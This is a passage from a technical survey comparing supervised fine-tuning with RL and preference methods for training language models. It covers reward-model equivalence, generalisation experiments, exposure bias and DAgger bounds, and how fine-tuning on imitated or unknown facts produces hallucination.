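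$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{student}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(a)/\beta\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\beta = 0.1$ controls how far the student may move.

The SFT model ends up with the higher expected reward, although its choices vary more. AI feedback improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher, because good actions rarely appear in the student's samples. The formula also multiplies the student's existing probabilities. If a good action earns 0.5 more than a common one, its probability relative to the common action rises by a factor of $e^{5}\approx 148$. But if the student originally chose the common action 10% of the time and the good one once in ten million, the good one remains thousands of times rarer. A smaller $\beta$ would move the student further but also magnify the effect of errors in the learned reward.

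The bandit fits some of the language-model results better than others. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, none of the compared answers came from GPT-4, so the student had no examples of that quality to learn from. With GPT-4 as the teacher, every pair included a GPT-4 answer, so a lack of good samples can't fully explain the result. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 usually preferred its own answer to the student's, in which case the student could learn little from its judgements beyond what it would learn from SFT on the same answers.

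Sharma and colleagues still expected AI feedback to work when the compared responses include good ones and the critic judges them well. They warned against applying their result to human feedback, because people often write worse answers than they would choose. They also noted that AI feedback may be a cheap way to train for safety, which AlpacaEval does not measure. The teacher models they used are now old, but the confound can recur whenever a new critic judges a student trained on an older model's responses.

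### When both routes lead to the same model

Sharma and colleagues varied the quality of the teacher. Swamy and colleagues asked why training a reward model and then using RL should work better than a direct method such as DPO when both learn from the same human judgements. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than those judgements do, and using it to score samples doesn't add any.

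Under ideal conditions, the two routes reach the same model. Both assume that people prefer response $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $r$ is a reward and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the direct route, the reward of a response is the logarithm of its probability under the model, $\ln q(y)$. In the RL route, the model that best balances reward against variety gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. If the reward model has learned $r(y)=\ln q(y)$, RL produces

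$$q^*(y)\;\propto\;e^{\ln q(y)}=q(y),$$

which is the model that the direct route had already found. The proof requires exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent the same set of reward functions as the language model. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a penalty for leaving a reference model.

They also prove a result about SFT itself. A method called SPIN treats demonstrations as preferred responses and the student's own samples as rejected ones. In a simplified version, its average update is identical to that of SFT, because the term for the student's samples cancels out:

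$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla \ln q(y)\big]=\sum_y \nabla q(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Sampling from the student helps only if something distinguishes its better responses from its worse ones. If training rejects every sample equally, the student can't learn which ones were bad.

In practice, the routes perform differently. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on the Reddit summarisation task in an offline arm and an online arm. Both arms began from the same SFT model and used the same judgements and DPO loss. The offline arm trained on the original pairs of summaries. In the online arm, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original judgements picked the best and worst for DPO. The online arm's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes. The experiment compares two ways of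 using judgements, and neither arm is plain SFT.

The researchers favour an explanation based on a gap between generating and verifying. If a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, a reward model can learn the simpler task from fewer examples. RL then only has to search among models that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches among all models. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model selected summaries about as well as one of equal size. Generating additional samples on new prompts nearly tripled the training data but barely helped.

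Two other experiments tested cases where the gap should disappear. In the first, the task was to write a two-word summary, and the online method gained only about 1 point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference summary. A model has to know the reference to verify such a summary, and if it knows the reference, it can write it. The online method gained nothing in this test, even though the model had not reached the maximum score, since further offline training still improved it slightly.

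These results support the explanation but don't establish it. For example, two-word summaries leave fewer new responses for sampling to find, which could also explain the result. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others they considered. If the hypothesis is right, RL should help most on long tasks that need planning, and its advantage should disappear with unlimited data.

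*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies RL using only demonstrations. After ordinary SFT, it rewards each new response by the log of the ratio of its probability under the SFT model to its probability under the base model, so a response scores well if SFT made it more likely. With Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 29.96 after SFT to 32.43. This gain can't be credited only to sampling from the student, because the RL stage also used prompts from a second dataset and had a different target. Its reward encourages the student to move further in the direction SFT had taken it, possibly beyond the teacher's own distribution.

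### The dispute over generalisation

A student may do well on familiar tasks and fail when the rules change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this by giving Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT and then continuing with either SFT or RL. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Other tests changed the cards' colour or the city being navigated. For the rule tests, the continued SFT and RL used equal amounts of computation.

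| Change at test time | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Card colour, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| New cities, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved every score, while more SFT lowered them all. RL's gains ranged from 3 to 61 points and depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. In the text card game, RL improved the score under the new rules by 0.5 points with one checking step and by 6 points with ten.

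SFT was still necessary in these experiments. RL applied directly to the base model failed because the software could not find an answer in the model's responses, as in the heart-medicine project. RL also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argued that SFT's poor generalization comes from the training data. If every training prompt says that a jack is worth 10, the student can reach a low loss without using that line. They tested the idea with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" failed completely when the prompt required numbers instead.

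The researchers then created a fake version of the test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the original words. A model trained from Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time, and one trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 90% of the time. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions. When the researchers replaced the four words with random ones in each training example, both models learned to follow unfamiliar instructions, and their success rate in the fake version fell to zero.

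Being able to follow new instructions did not make the models better at harder puzzles. To improve performance on those puzzles, Lin and colleagues added written reasoning to the demonstrations. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, same task | Sokoban, new symbols for moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11–13 | Cards, five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
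| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 100% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

With both changes, SFT beat RL on every test in the table. For Llama, RL remained better with five cards, at 37% against 23%. In the same table, varied prompts alone raised success with the new face-card values only from 6% to 7% on the card test that Chu and colleagues had used. Written reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement.

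Lin and colleagues produced that reasoning by training Qwen3-8B on each task with RL, then sampling 16 responses to every prompt and keeping the correct ones. The student models may have learned a general method that RL had found. The experiment shows that SFT can teach such a method, but not that SFT can replace RL when no suitable teacher exists. It also covers only two tasks and two student models, and the researchers chose which checkpoints to report by average score on the tests themselves, including the changed ones.

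Both titles are too broad. SFT does not always memorise, since students trained with the same loss generalised well once the demonstrations contained varied instructions and reasoning. But the comparison with RL is still incomplete, because Lin and colleagues did not report how RL performs with and without varied prompts.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause in the data. It accepts that RL generalizes better in models that process images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap. It notes that small models trained by SFT on a stronger model's answers can outperform models trained with RL at reasoning.

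Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, attribute SFT's weakness to demonstrations that match the student poorly. They give less weight to examples whose average loss per token is unusually high for the batch. An example one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. They also have the student rewrite a few examples to which it persistently assigns low probability. Their method outperformed both ordinary SFT and DFT in mathematical reasoning across every model family tested, with the largest gains on the hardest benchmarks. This suggests that some of SFT's weakness comes from how it uses demonstrations, although down-weighting unfamiliar examples could discard what the student most needs to learn.

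### What a fair baseline requires

In a fair comparison, SFT uses the same prompts as the competing method. InstructGPT's SFT model was trained on fewer than half as many prompts as its reward model. Sharma and colleagues avoided this imbalance by training the SFT-only models on every prompt in the pipeline. For both methods, the training prompts should also vary in whatever the test will vary. Otherwise, the result may only show that the student didn't have to use its instructions during training.

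For a fair comparison, the teacher should be as strong as the critic. If GPT-4 judges responses for preference learning or RL, it should also write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Human labellers should likewise put as much time and care into demonstrations as into comparisons. If the teacher was itself trained with RL, as in the work of Lin and colleagues, the comparison should also count the resources used for that training. A separate judge should then score the results, so that neither method benefits from copying the judge's style.

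A lab training the strongest model available has no stronger model to write demonstrations, and its critic may be a copy of the student. In that case, the appropriate SFT baseline is to have the student write several responses to each prompt, have the critic choose the best one, and fine-tune the student on the chosen responses. RL should then be judged by whether it improves the student more than this baseline does with the same critic.

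## Errors that build up when the student writes its own text

A student that trains on its own best responses learns from prefixes it could easily write again, but ordinary SFT uses the teacher's prefixes. In the Tanzania example, the student never learned how to continue from "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam", because a teacher that answers correctly doesn't write that.

Suppose the trained student is asked for the capital of Tanzania. It gives "Dodoma" a probability of 98% but happens to sample "Dar", then completes the name with "es Salaam". The teacher's answers usually added that the government chose the city for its central location, so the student may now write this about a port on the coast. This second false statement would make the text even less like the training data. The student could instead correct itself, but the training data contained no example of doing so. The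 mismatch between teacher-written prefixes in training and student-written prefixes in use is called exposure bias. It can lead to compounding error, where the total error grows along the sequence.

Researchers worked on this problem before large language models. As *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) recounts, scheduled sampling (2015) gradually replaced tokens of the training text with the model's own, and professor forcing (2016) trained a network to behave the same way on its own text as on the training text. Later work linked exposure bias to invented content in machine translation but questioned how large the effect is in open-ended writing.

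### Why the error can grow with the square of the length

The best-known result comes from robotics and game playing. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the gap between an imitator's performance and its teacher's can grow with the square of the task's length. The argument also applies to text if each token counts as a step.

Suppose the teacher always gives the same response to a given prompt, of length $T$, and each token earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the student, given the teacher's prefix, picks a different token from the teacher at position $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first slip, the student's text is identical to the teacher's, so the first slip comes at position $s$ with probability at most $\epsilon_s$. The probability that the student has slipped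 by position $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t$. The training loss gives no information about what the student does after a slip, so the proof assumes the worst, which is that every later token is worthless. Adding up the losses over all positions gives

$$J(p)-J(q)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\epsilon_s\;\le\;T\sum_{s=1}^{T}\epsilon_s\;=\;T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to slip, and the other counts the tokens that a single slip can spoil.

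The table applies this reasoning to a student that makes an error on one token in 10,000. In the third column, an error ruins the rest of the answer. In the last column, the student recovers quickly, and each error ruins five tokens.

| Length of answer | Answers with a slip | Average tokens lost without repair | Average tokens lost with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
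| 1,000 tokens | 10% | about 50 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 tokens | 63% | about 3,700 | 5 |

At 1,000 tokens, about 10% of answers contain a slip. On average, the slip comes about halfway through and ruins the remaining 500 or so tokens, so the average loss across all answers is about 50 tokens. The formula $T^2\epsilon$ gives 100 because it counts every slip as if it came at the start. An answer ten times as long loses up to a hundred times as much if the student can't recover from slips, but only ten times as much if it can. For long answers, the ability to recover therefore matters far more than a modest change in the slip rate.

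### DAgger: asking the teacher about the student's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method that teaches recovery directly. They called it DAgger, for "dataset aggregation", and presented it at a 2011 conference. It works in a loop:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains on the recorded situations and actions.
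2. The student performs the task. In every situation it reaches, the teacher notes what it would have done, but the student's action is the one that takes effect.
3. The software adds these notes to all the earlier data and retrains the student on everything.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developers keep the version of the student that does best on a validation test.

In early rounds, the teacher can also take over some of the time, so that a poor student doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better student would never reach.

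The guarantee depends on how much damage one wrong step does if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Call the largest such loss $u$. Now imagine that the student writes the first $t$ tokens of an answer and the teacher finishes it, and let $J_t$ be the expected reward. Then $J_0$ is the teacher's score and $J_T$ is the student's. Going from $t-1$ to $t$ lets the student write one more token. If it differs from the teacher there with probability $\epsilon_t$, the reward falls by at most $u\epsilon_t$. Summing these steps gives

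$$J(p)-J(q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_{t-1}-J_t\big)\;\le\;uT\epsilon.$$

If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to length. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even the teacher may be unable to finish the task. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate on its own prefixes, which SFT never measures and DAgger's loop is designed to reduce. The proof that the loop succeeds assumes a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, a well-behaved loss function, and a single student that can do well on all the collected data.

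Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. With plain imitation, extra laps by the human expert didn't reduce the student's falls, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so an imitator that got stuck against one often stayed there. Students trained with DAgger got stuck during training and learned how to get free.

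DAgger's gain was smaller when a student read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Most of the student's input was the image, which its earlier mistakes couldn't change. Earlier mistakes affect a language model more when it is partway through a long answer, because much of its input is text it has written itself.

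All of these students were simple linear models. The Mario teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which the student couldn't see. The students probably couldn't have copied their teachers exactly even with unlimited data, and later theory shows how much that matters.

### What the log loss changes

Foster and colleagues found that whether training on a fixed set of teacher responses suits long tasks depends on how the student learns. The two bounds seem to show that it is a poor choice, but the classic analysis starts from an average error rate per step and covers every student with that rate. Foster and colleagues' analysis starts from the number of training responses and covers only the student that the SFT loss selects.

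For a teacher that always gives the same response to a prompt, their theorem needs the following conditions:

- The training data consists of $n$ independently sampled teacher responses.
- Training chooses the student with the lowest log loss from a set $\Pi$ of candidates.
- The set includes an exact copy of the teacher.
- The total reward for a response lies between 0 and $R$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

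$$J(p)-J(q)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length $T$ does not appear in the guarantee. If a correct answer earns one point and the set of candidates stays the same, the guarantee is as good for 10,000 tokens as for 100.

The proof avoids compounding error by considering whole responses. The student either reproduces the teacher's response exactly or departs from it somewhere, and departing lowers the reward by at most $R$. Whether the student writes freely or an observer checks its choices against the teacher's text, the probability of departing is one minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's whole response. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the latter probability, so minimizing it through SFT makes departures less likely. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of candidates. In terms of the earlier table, the share of answers with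 a slip would not rise with length. If slips were spread evenly, the rate per token would have to fall as answers got longer.

The shortfall can still depend on length through the other terms. If every token can earn a full point, then $R=T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, as it does for DAgger when recovery is easy. If the student had separate weights for every position, the logarithm of the number of candidates would also grow with $T$. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, avoid this problem by using the same weights at every position.

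Most language-model teachers also sample their responses, so the same prompt can produce different text. For such teachers, the main term of the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

up to a constant, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the teacher's random choices affect its reward and is never more than $R^2$. Halving this term takes four times the data instead of twice, but it still doesn't depend on length if $R$ is fixed. If reward accumulates with every token, the number of responses needed can grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, even for a student that can consult the teacher during training.

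Foster and colleagues also proved that online methods, in which the teacher responds to the student's own attempts, have no general advantage under these conditions. They built a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate students, in which one wrong action loses at most one point. Even in this task, for any method, online or not, there is a teacher and reward for which the expected shortfall is at least a constant times $T/n$. SFT already achieves that rate, and DAgger cannot beat it on every problem.

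Online learning can still do better on particular problems. In one of the paper's examples, which has two steps, the teacher's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a wrong first action is easy to correct. A student that only sees demonstrations has to learn the pattern, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations, whereas a student trained with DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few attempts. Foster and colleagues expect online learning to help in practice for reasons like this one. They add that many experiments favouring online learning used other loss functions and didn't check whether the log loss would have closed the gap.

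In their own experiments, the researchers gave students the same architecture as their teachers and varied the length of the task. As the task grew from 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall hardly changed for a simulated walking robot and shrank slightly in an Atari game. In the test closest to language, small GPT-2-style models had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and the shortfall grew with length. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex model, which enlarges the set of candidates. As evidence, they found that the teacher network's weights grew with length. This fits the theorem, but a developer would still see the student do worse on longer sequences.

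### When the student cannot represent the teacher

The condition most likely to fail in distillation is that some candidate student matches the teacher exactly. A student may be too small, like the one that couldn't distinguish two poets, or it may lack information the teacher had, as in the Mario experiment. Statisticians call this failure misspecification.

Minimizing log loss can select the student that reproduces the teacher's responses less often when no exact copy of the teacher is available. Suppose every response has 1,000 tokens, the teacher always gives the same response to a prompt, and training can select only one of two students. Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the last it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1%. Student B gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 99.6% on every prompt. A's average loss per response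 is about 4.6 and B's is about 4.0, so SFT selects B. But A reproduces the teacher's response 99.9% of the time, while B does so less than 2% of the time. If an exact copy of the teacher were available, its loss would be zero and SFT would select it.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how bad this can get. They measure the gap between teacher and student by the squared Hellinger distance,

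$$D^2(p,q)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\Big)^2,$$

which is zero for identical distributions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the student's expected reward is at most $D$ below the teacher's. The researchers then ask for the smallest factor $C$ such that, with enough data,

$$D^2(p,q)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{q'\in\Pi}D^2(p,q').$$

If the factor $C$ were 1, training would find the best available student. For next-token prediction with the log loss, $C$ can grow at least in proportion to $T$, even when every candidate gives reasonable probabilities to every token. Ignoring constants, suppose the best available student has $D^2=0.0001$, so its shortfall is at most 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, SFT might instead produce a student with $D^2=0.1$, whose shortfall could be as large as 0.32 under the same limit. In this setting, errors can build up with length, and more data doesn't help.

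A different training objective could avoid the problem in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues show that comparing candidates on whole responses keeps the factor constant, but this estimator requires a search that is impractical for large models. Any method that sums a separate loss for each token has a factor at least proportional to $T$ in some cases. They also prove that, for a simplified family of language models with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with length, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

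These results describe worst cases. In the example behind the limit on token-by-token losses, the best student differs from the teacher by only $2^{-T}$, which is far too small to matter in practice. The same limit applies to Forward training, an online method from Ross and Bagnell's paper that trains on situations the student itself reached, so moving to the student's own text doesn't always remove the difficulty. The log loss does much better when the best student is close to the teacher by a stricter measure, one that heavily penalises giving too little probability to anything the teacher writes, but Student A in the example isn't close by that measure.

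### Measurements in language models

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure the effect in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They gave the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens. The teacher was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position, then compared the total on real text with the total on the generated continuations. If errors didn't build up, the two totals would be equal.

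The total error on GPT-2's own text grew faster than in proportion to length, as the theory predicts, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. The total was 39% higher than it would have been without accumulation when GPT-2 used ordinary sampling, 61% higher when it always chose the most likely token, and 70% higher with beam search, which looks for a likely sequence. These increases are far below the theoretical maximum. For 512 tokens, the quadratic bound allows a total 512 times as large as the total without accumulation. Much of the effect also came from how tokens were chosen, since always taking the most likely one made GPT-2 repeat itself constantly.

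Researchers have since applied the metric to other kinds of model, though its meaning is not always clear. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) uses it on distilled models that handle images and text. A negative value means that the student is closer to the teacher on student-written text than on teacher-written text. The paper treats this as a sign that exposure bias persists, but it also means that the student's own prefixes did not increase its error, which is the opposite of compounding.

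Papers from 2026 often present compounding error as a general fact about training on teacher responses. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) derives an upper limit on total error over $K$ episodes, of order $\epsilon K^2$ for training on a fixed dataset and $\epsilon K$ for training on the student's own histories. Comparing upper limits doesn't show that the fixed dataset produces the larger error. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) states that training on the teacher's text produces compounding error in long generations, and *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) states that it makes recovery difficult. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) states that an initial error inevitably leads to more. The papers make these claims without stating the conditions on the loss, the reward and the student's capacity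 that determine whether they hold.

Wang, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on reasoning by larger models and compared its next-token predictions after its own text with those after the teacher's text. The difference grew as the reasoning got longer. This is weak evidence of accumulating errors, because two correct solutions to the same problem also diverge in wording, so even a perfect student's predictions would differ between them. The teacher's predictions also differed increasingly between the two texts. A better test would compare the student's predictions with the teacher's on the same prefix, as Arora and colleagues did, or check whether the student's final answers become less accurate with length on problems of equal difficulty.

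In experiments on mixing hard and soft labels, Wang and colleagues split the student's error on its own text into its error on the teacher's text and the extra error from continuing its own text instead of the teacher's. They use this extra error as their measure of exposure bias. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 7-billion-parameter one, adding hard labels reduced the extra error by more than it increased the error on the teacher's text. Developers can therefore measure exposure bias in modern models and reduce it without training on anything the student wrote. The researchers also define a measure of how much damage a single wrong token does, similar to $u$ in the analysis of DAgger. They force that token at one position and let the teacher write everything else.

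In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) reduced exposure bias in another way by training the student's intermediate layers, as well as its output, to match the teacher's. They distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 120 million and scored the smaller model's responses by their overlap with reference answers.

| Training method | Text used in training | Average score |
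|---|---|---|
| SFT | fixed | 16.56 |
| Soft labels, forward KL | fixed | 17.20 |
| GKD | student's own | 17.51 |
| DistiLLM | student's own | 17.88 |
| DistillLens | fixed | 21.12 |
| MiniLLM | student's own | 21.32 |

Two of the three methods that trained on the student's own text barely improved on soft labels, while DistillLens nearly matched the best of the three using a fixed dataset. The methods differ in their loss functions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of whose text the student trained on. But it does show that switching to the student's text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gain, at least in small, old models.

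SFT data can also include examples of recovery from mistakes. Reasoning models often check and correct their own earlier steps, so a student trained on their reasoning sees some mistakes repaired, but these are the teacher's mistakes. Wang, Yan and colleagues build examples from the student's mistakes. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher scores each step by the probability it assigns to the wording. When a step scores too low, the teacher continues the solution from just before the sharpest drop in the scores so far. The final training example keeps the student's faulty steps, adds a transition, and then gives the teacher's correction. Fine-tuning on such examples improved reasoning performance by about 3% on average. On-policy distillation goes further by training the student without teacher-written text.

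## Knowledge and skill that teacher responses do not carry

A student that recovers well from its own mistakes still can't answer correctly without the necessary facts or skills. In 2023, Alpaca and Vicuna made SFT seem able to supply these cheaply, and some commentators concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models to imitate ChatGPT and measuring what they had learned.

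The researchers fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

However, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on the standard tests MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (programming). Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more ChatGPT data did not.

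The training mostly changed the students' style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on the most data and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was entirely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

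Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained students on those alone.

| Training data | 7B model, Natural Questions score | 13B model, Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

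ChatGPT scored 31. The test only accepts answers that match the reference wording, so a correct fact inside a chatty sentence can count as wrong. Some of the drop after broad imitation is therefore probably due to a change of style, and some of the gain after narrow imitation probably comes from learning to answer in a few words. The 6,000 examples likely contained few of the test answers, so the students were probably drawing on facts from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning in general as a lightweight way to get a model to use what it already knows. They also warn that imitating a better-informed teacher may train the student to guess.

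### How imitation can teach invention

The student that couldn't distinguish two poets guessed between their birth years. A student trained on a thousand such questions can learn a broader habit of answering with a four-digit year, usually in the 1800s. When a user asks when an obscure composer who wasn't in the data was born, the student gives a plausible year as confidently as the teacher would.

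Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a prediction. Let $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ be the training examples that the base model can't answer. A student that can't tell these questions apart does best with a single "blind guess" for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}-\ln P(y_i).$$

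On unfamiliar examples, the student minimizes the SFT loss by giving each response a probability equal to its frequency among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the student would use these same probabilities whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the student favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached 50% B and 50% C, whatever the correct answer was.

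Researchers trained three students on open-ended trivia questions with different labels. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" on questions the base model had failed, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained equally often on easy and hard ones. The "I don't know" labels therefore have to match the gaps in the student's own knowledge. A stronger teacher that admits ignorance does so according to its own gaps, so its responses can still mislead the student.

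RL can cause the same problem. When Kang and colleagues penalised abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer, the model learned to guess. It learned to abstain when abstaining carried no penalty.

Learning new facts can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) took a large set of factual questions and asked Google's PaLM 2-S each one 170 times, using varied prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

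The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it fitted the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple linear formula described test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half costs about four percentage points.

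After 50 passes through a set containing only unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that it had originally answered most reliably. When the researchers stopped training at the point where accuracy on a separate set peaked, usually after five to ten passes, the figure was 95.6%. Removing the unknown examples also prevented most of the damage from long training. But training on facts that the model recalled some of the time gave higher overall accuracy than training on only the best-known facts, 43.6% against 40.5%.

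### Invented facts and overwritten facts

The damage that Gekhman and colleagues found may occur because training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of asserting things, or because the new facts interfere with similar ones already stored. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated these explanations by teaching a small Qwen model which countries various made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds train the model to assert facts it did not learn in pretraining, so a habit of asserting should do equal harm with either.

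After the model was trained on a million new facts about realistic names, its accuracy on facts it already knew had fallen 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was never more than 4 points. Partly scrambled names caused intermediate drops, which were larger when the model's internal representations of the names more closely resembled those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a table of associations between vectors. Let $k$ be the vector for a place, $u$ the output vector for a country, $\bar u$ the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and $\eta$ the learning rate. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" then changes the score for "Greece" as Milan's country by about

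$$\eta\,\langle u_{\text{Greece}},\,u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the model. It is large for a city-like name and smaller for a random identifier.

This result is compatible with the blind-guess explanation. Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions the model had previously answered correctly, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions the model could never answer. A single training run can make a model lose some facts through interference and invent others through blind guessing.

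### Remedies and their costs

To limit interference, Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. Accuracy on other known facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

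When developers don't want the student to learn new facts, they can update only its attention layers, the parts that move information between tokens. A model trained this way learned 1% of the new facts and answered 93% of the held-out known questions correctly, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT. Both remedies also worked on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Factual accuracy fell below the highest level in any run by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training. The model followed instructions slightly less well after attention-only training than after ordinary SFT.

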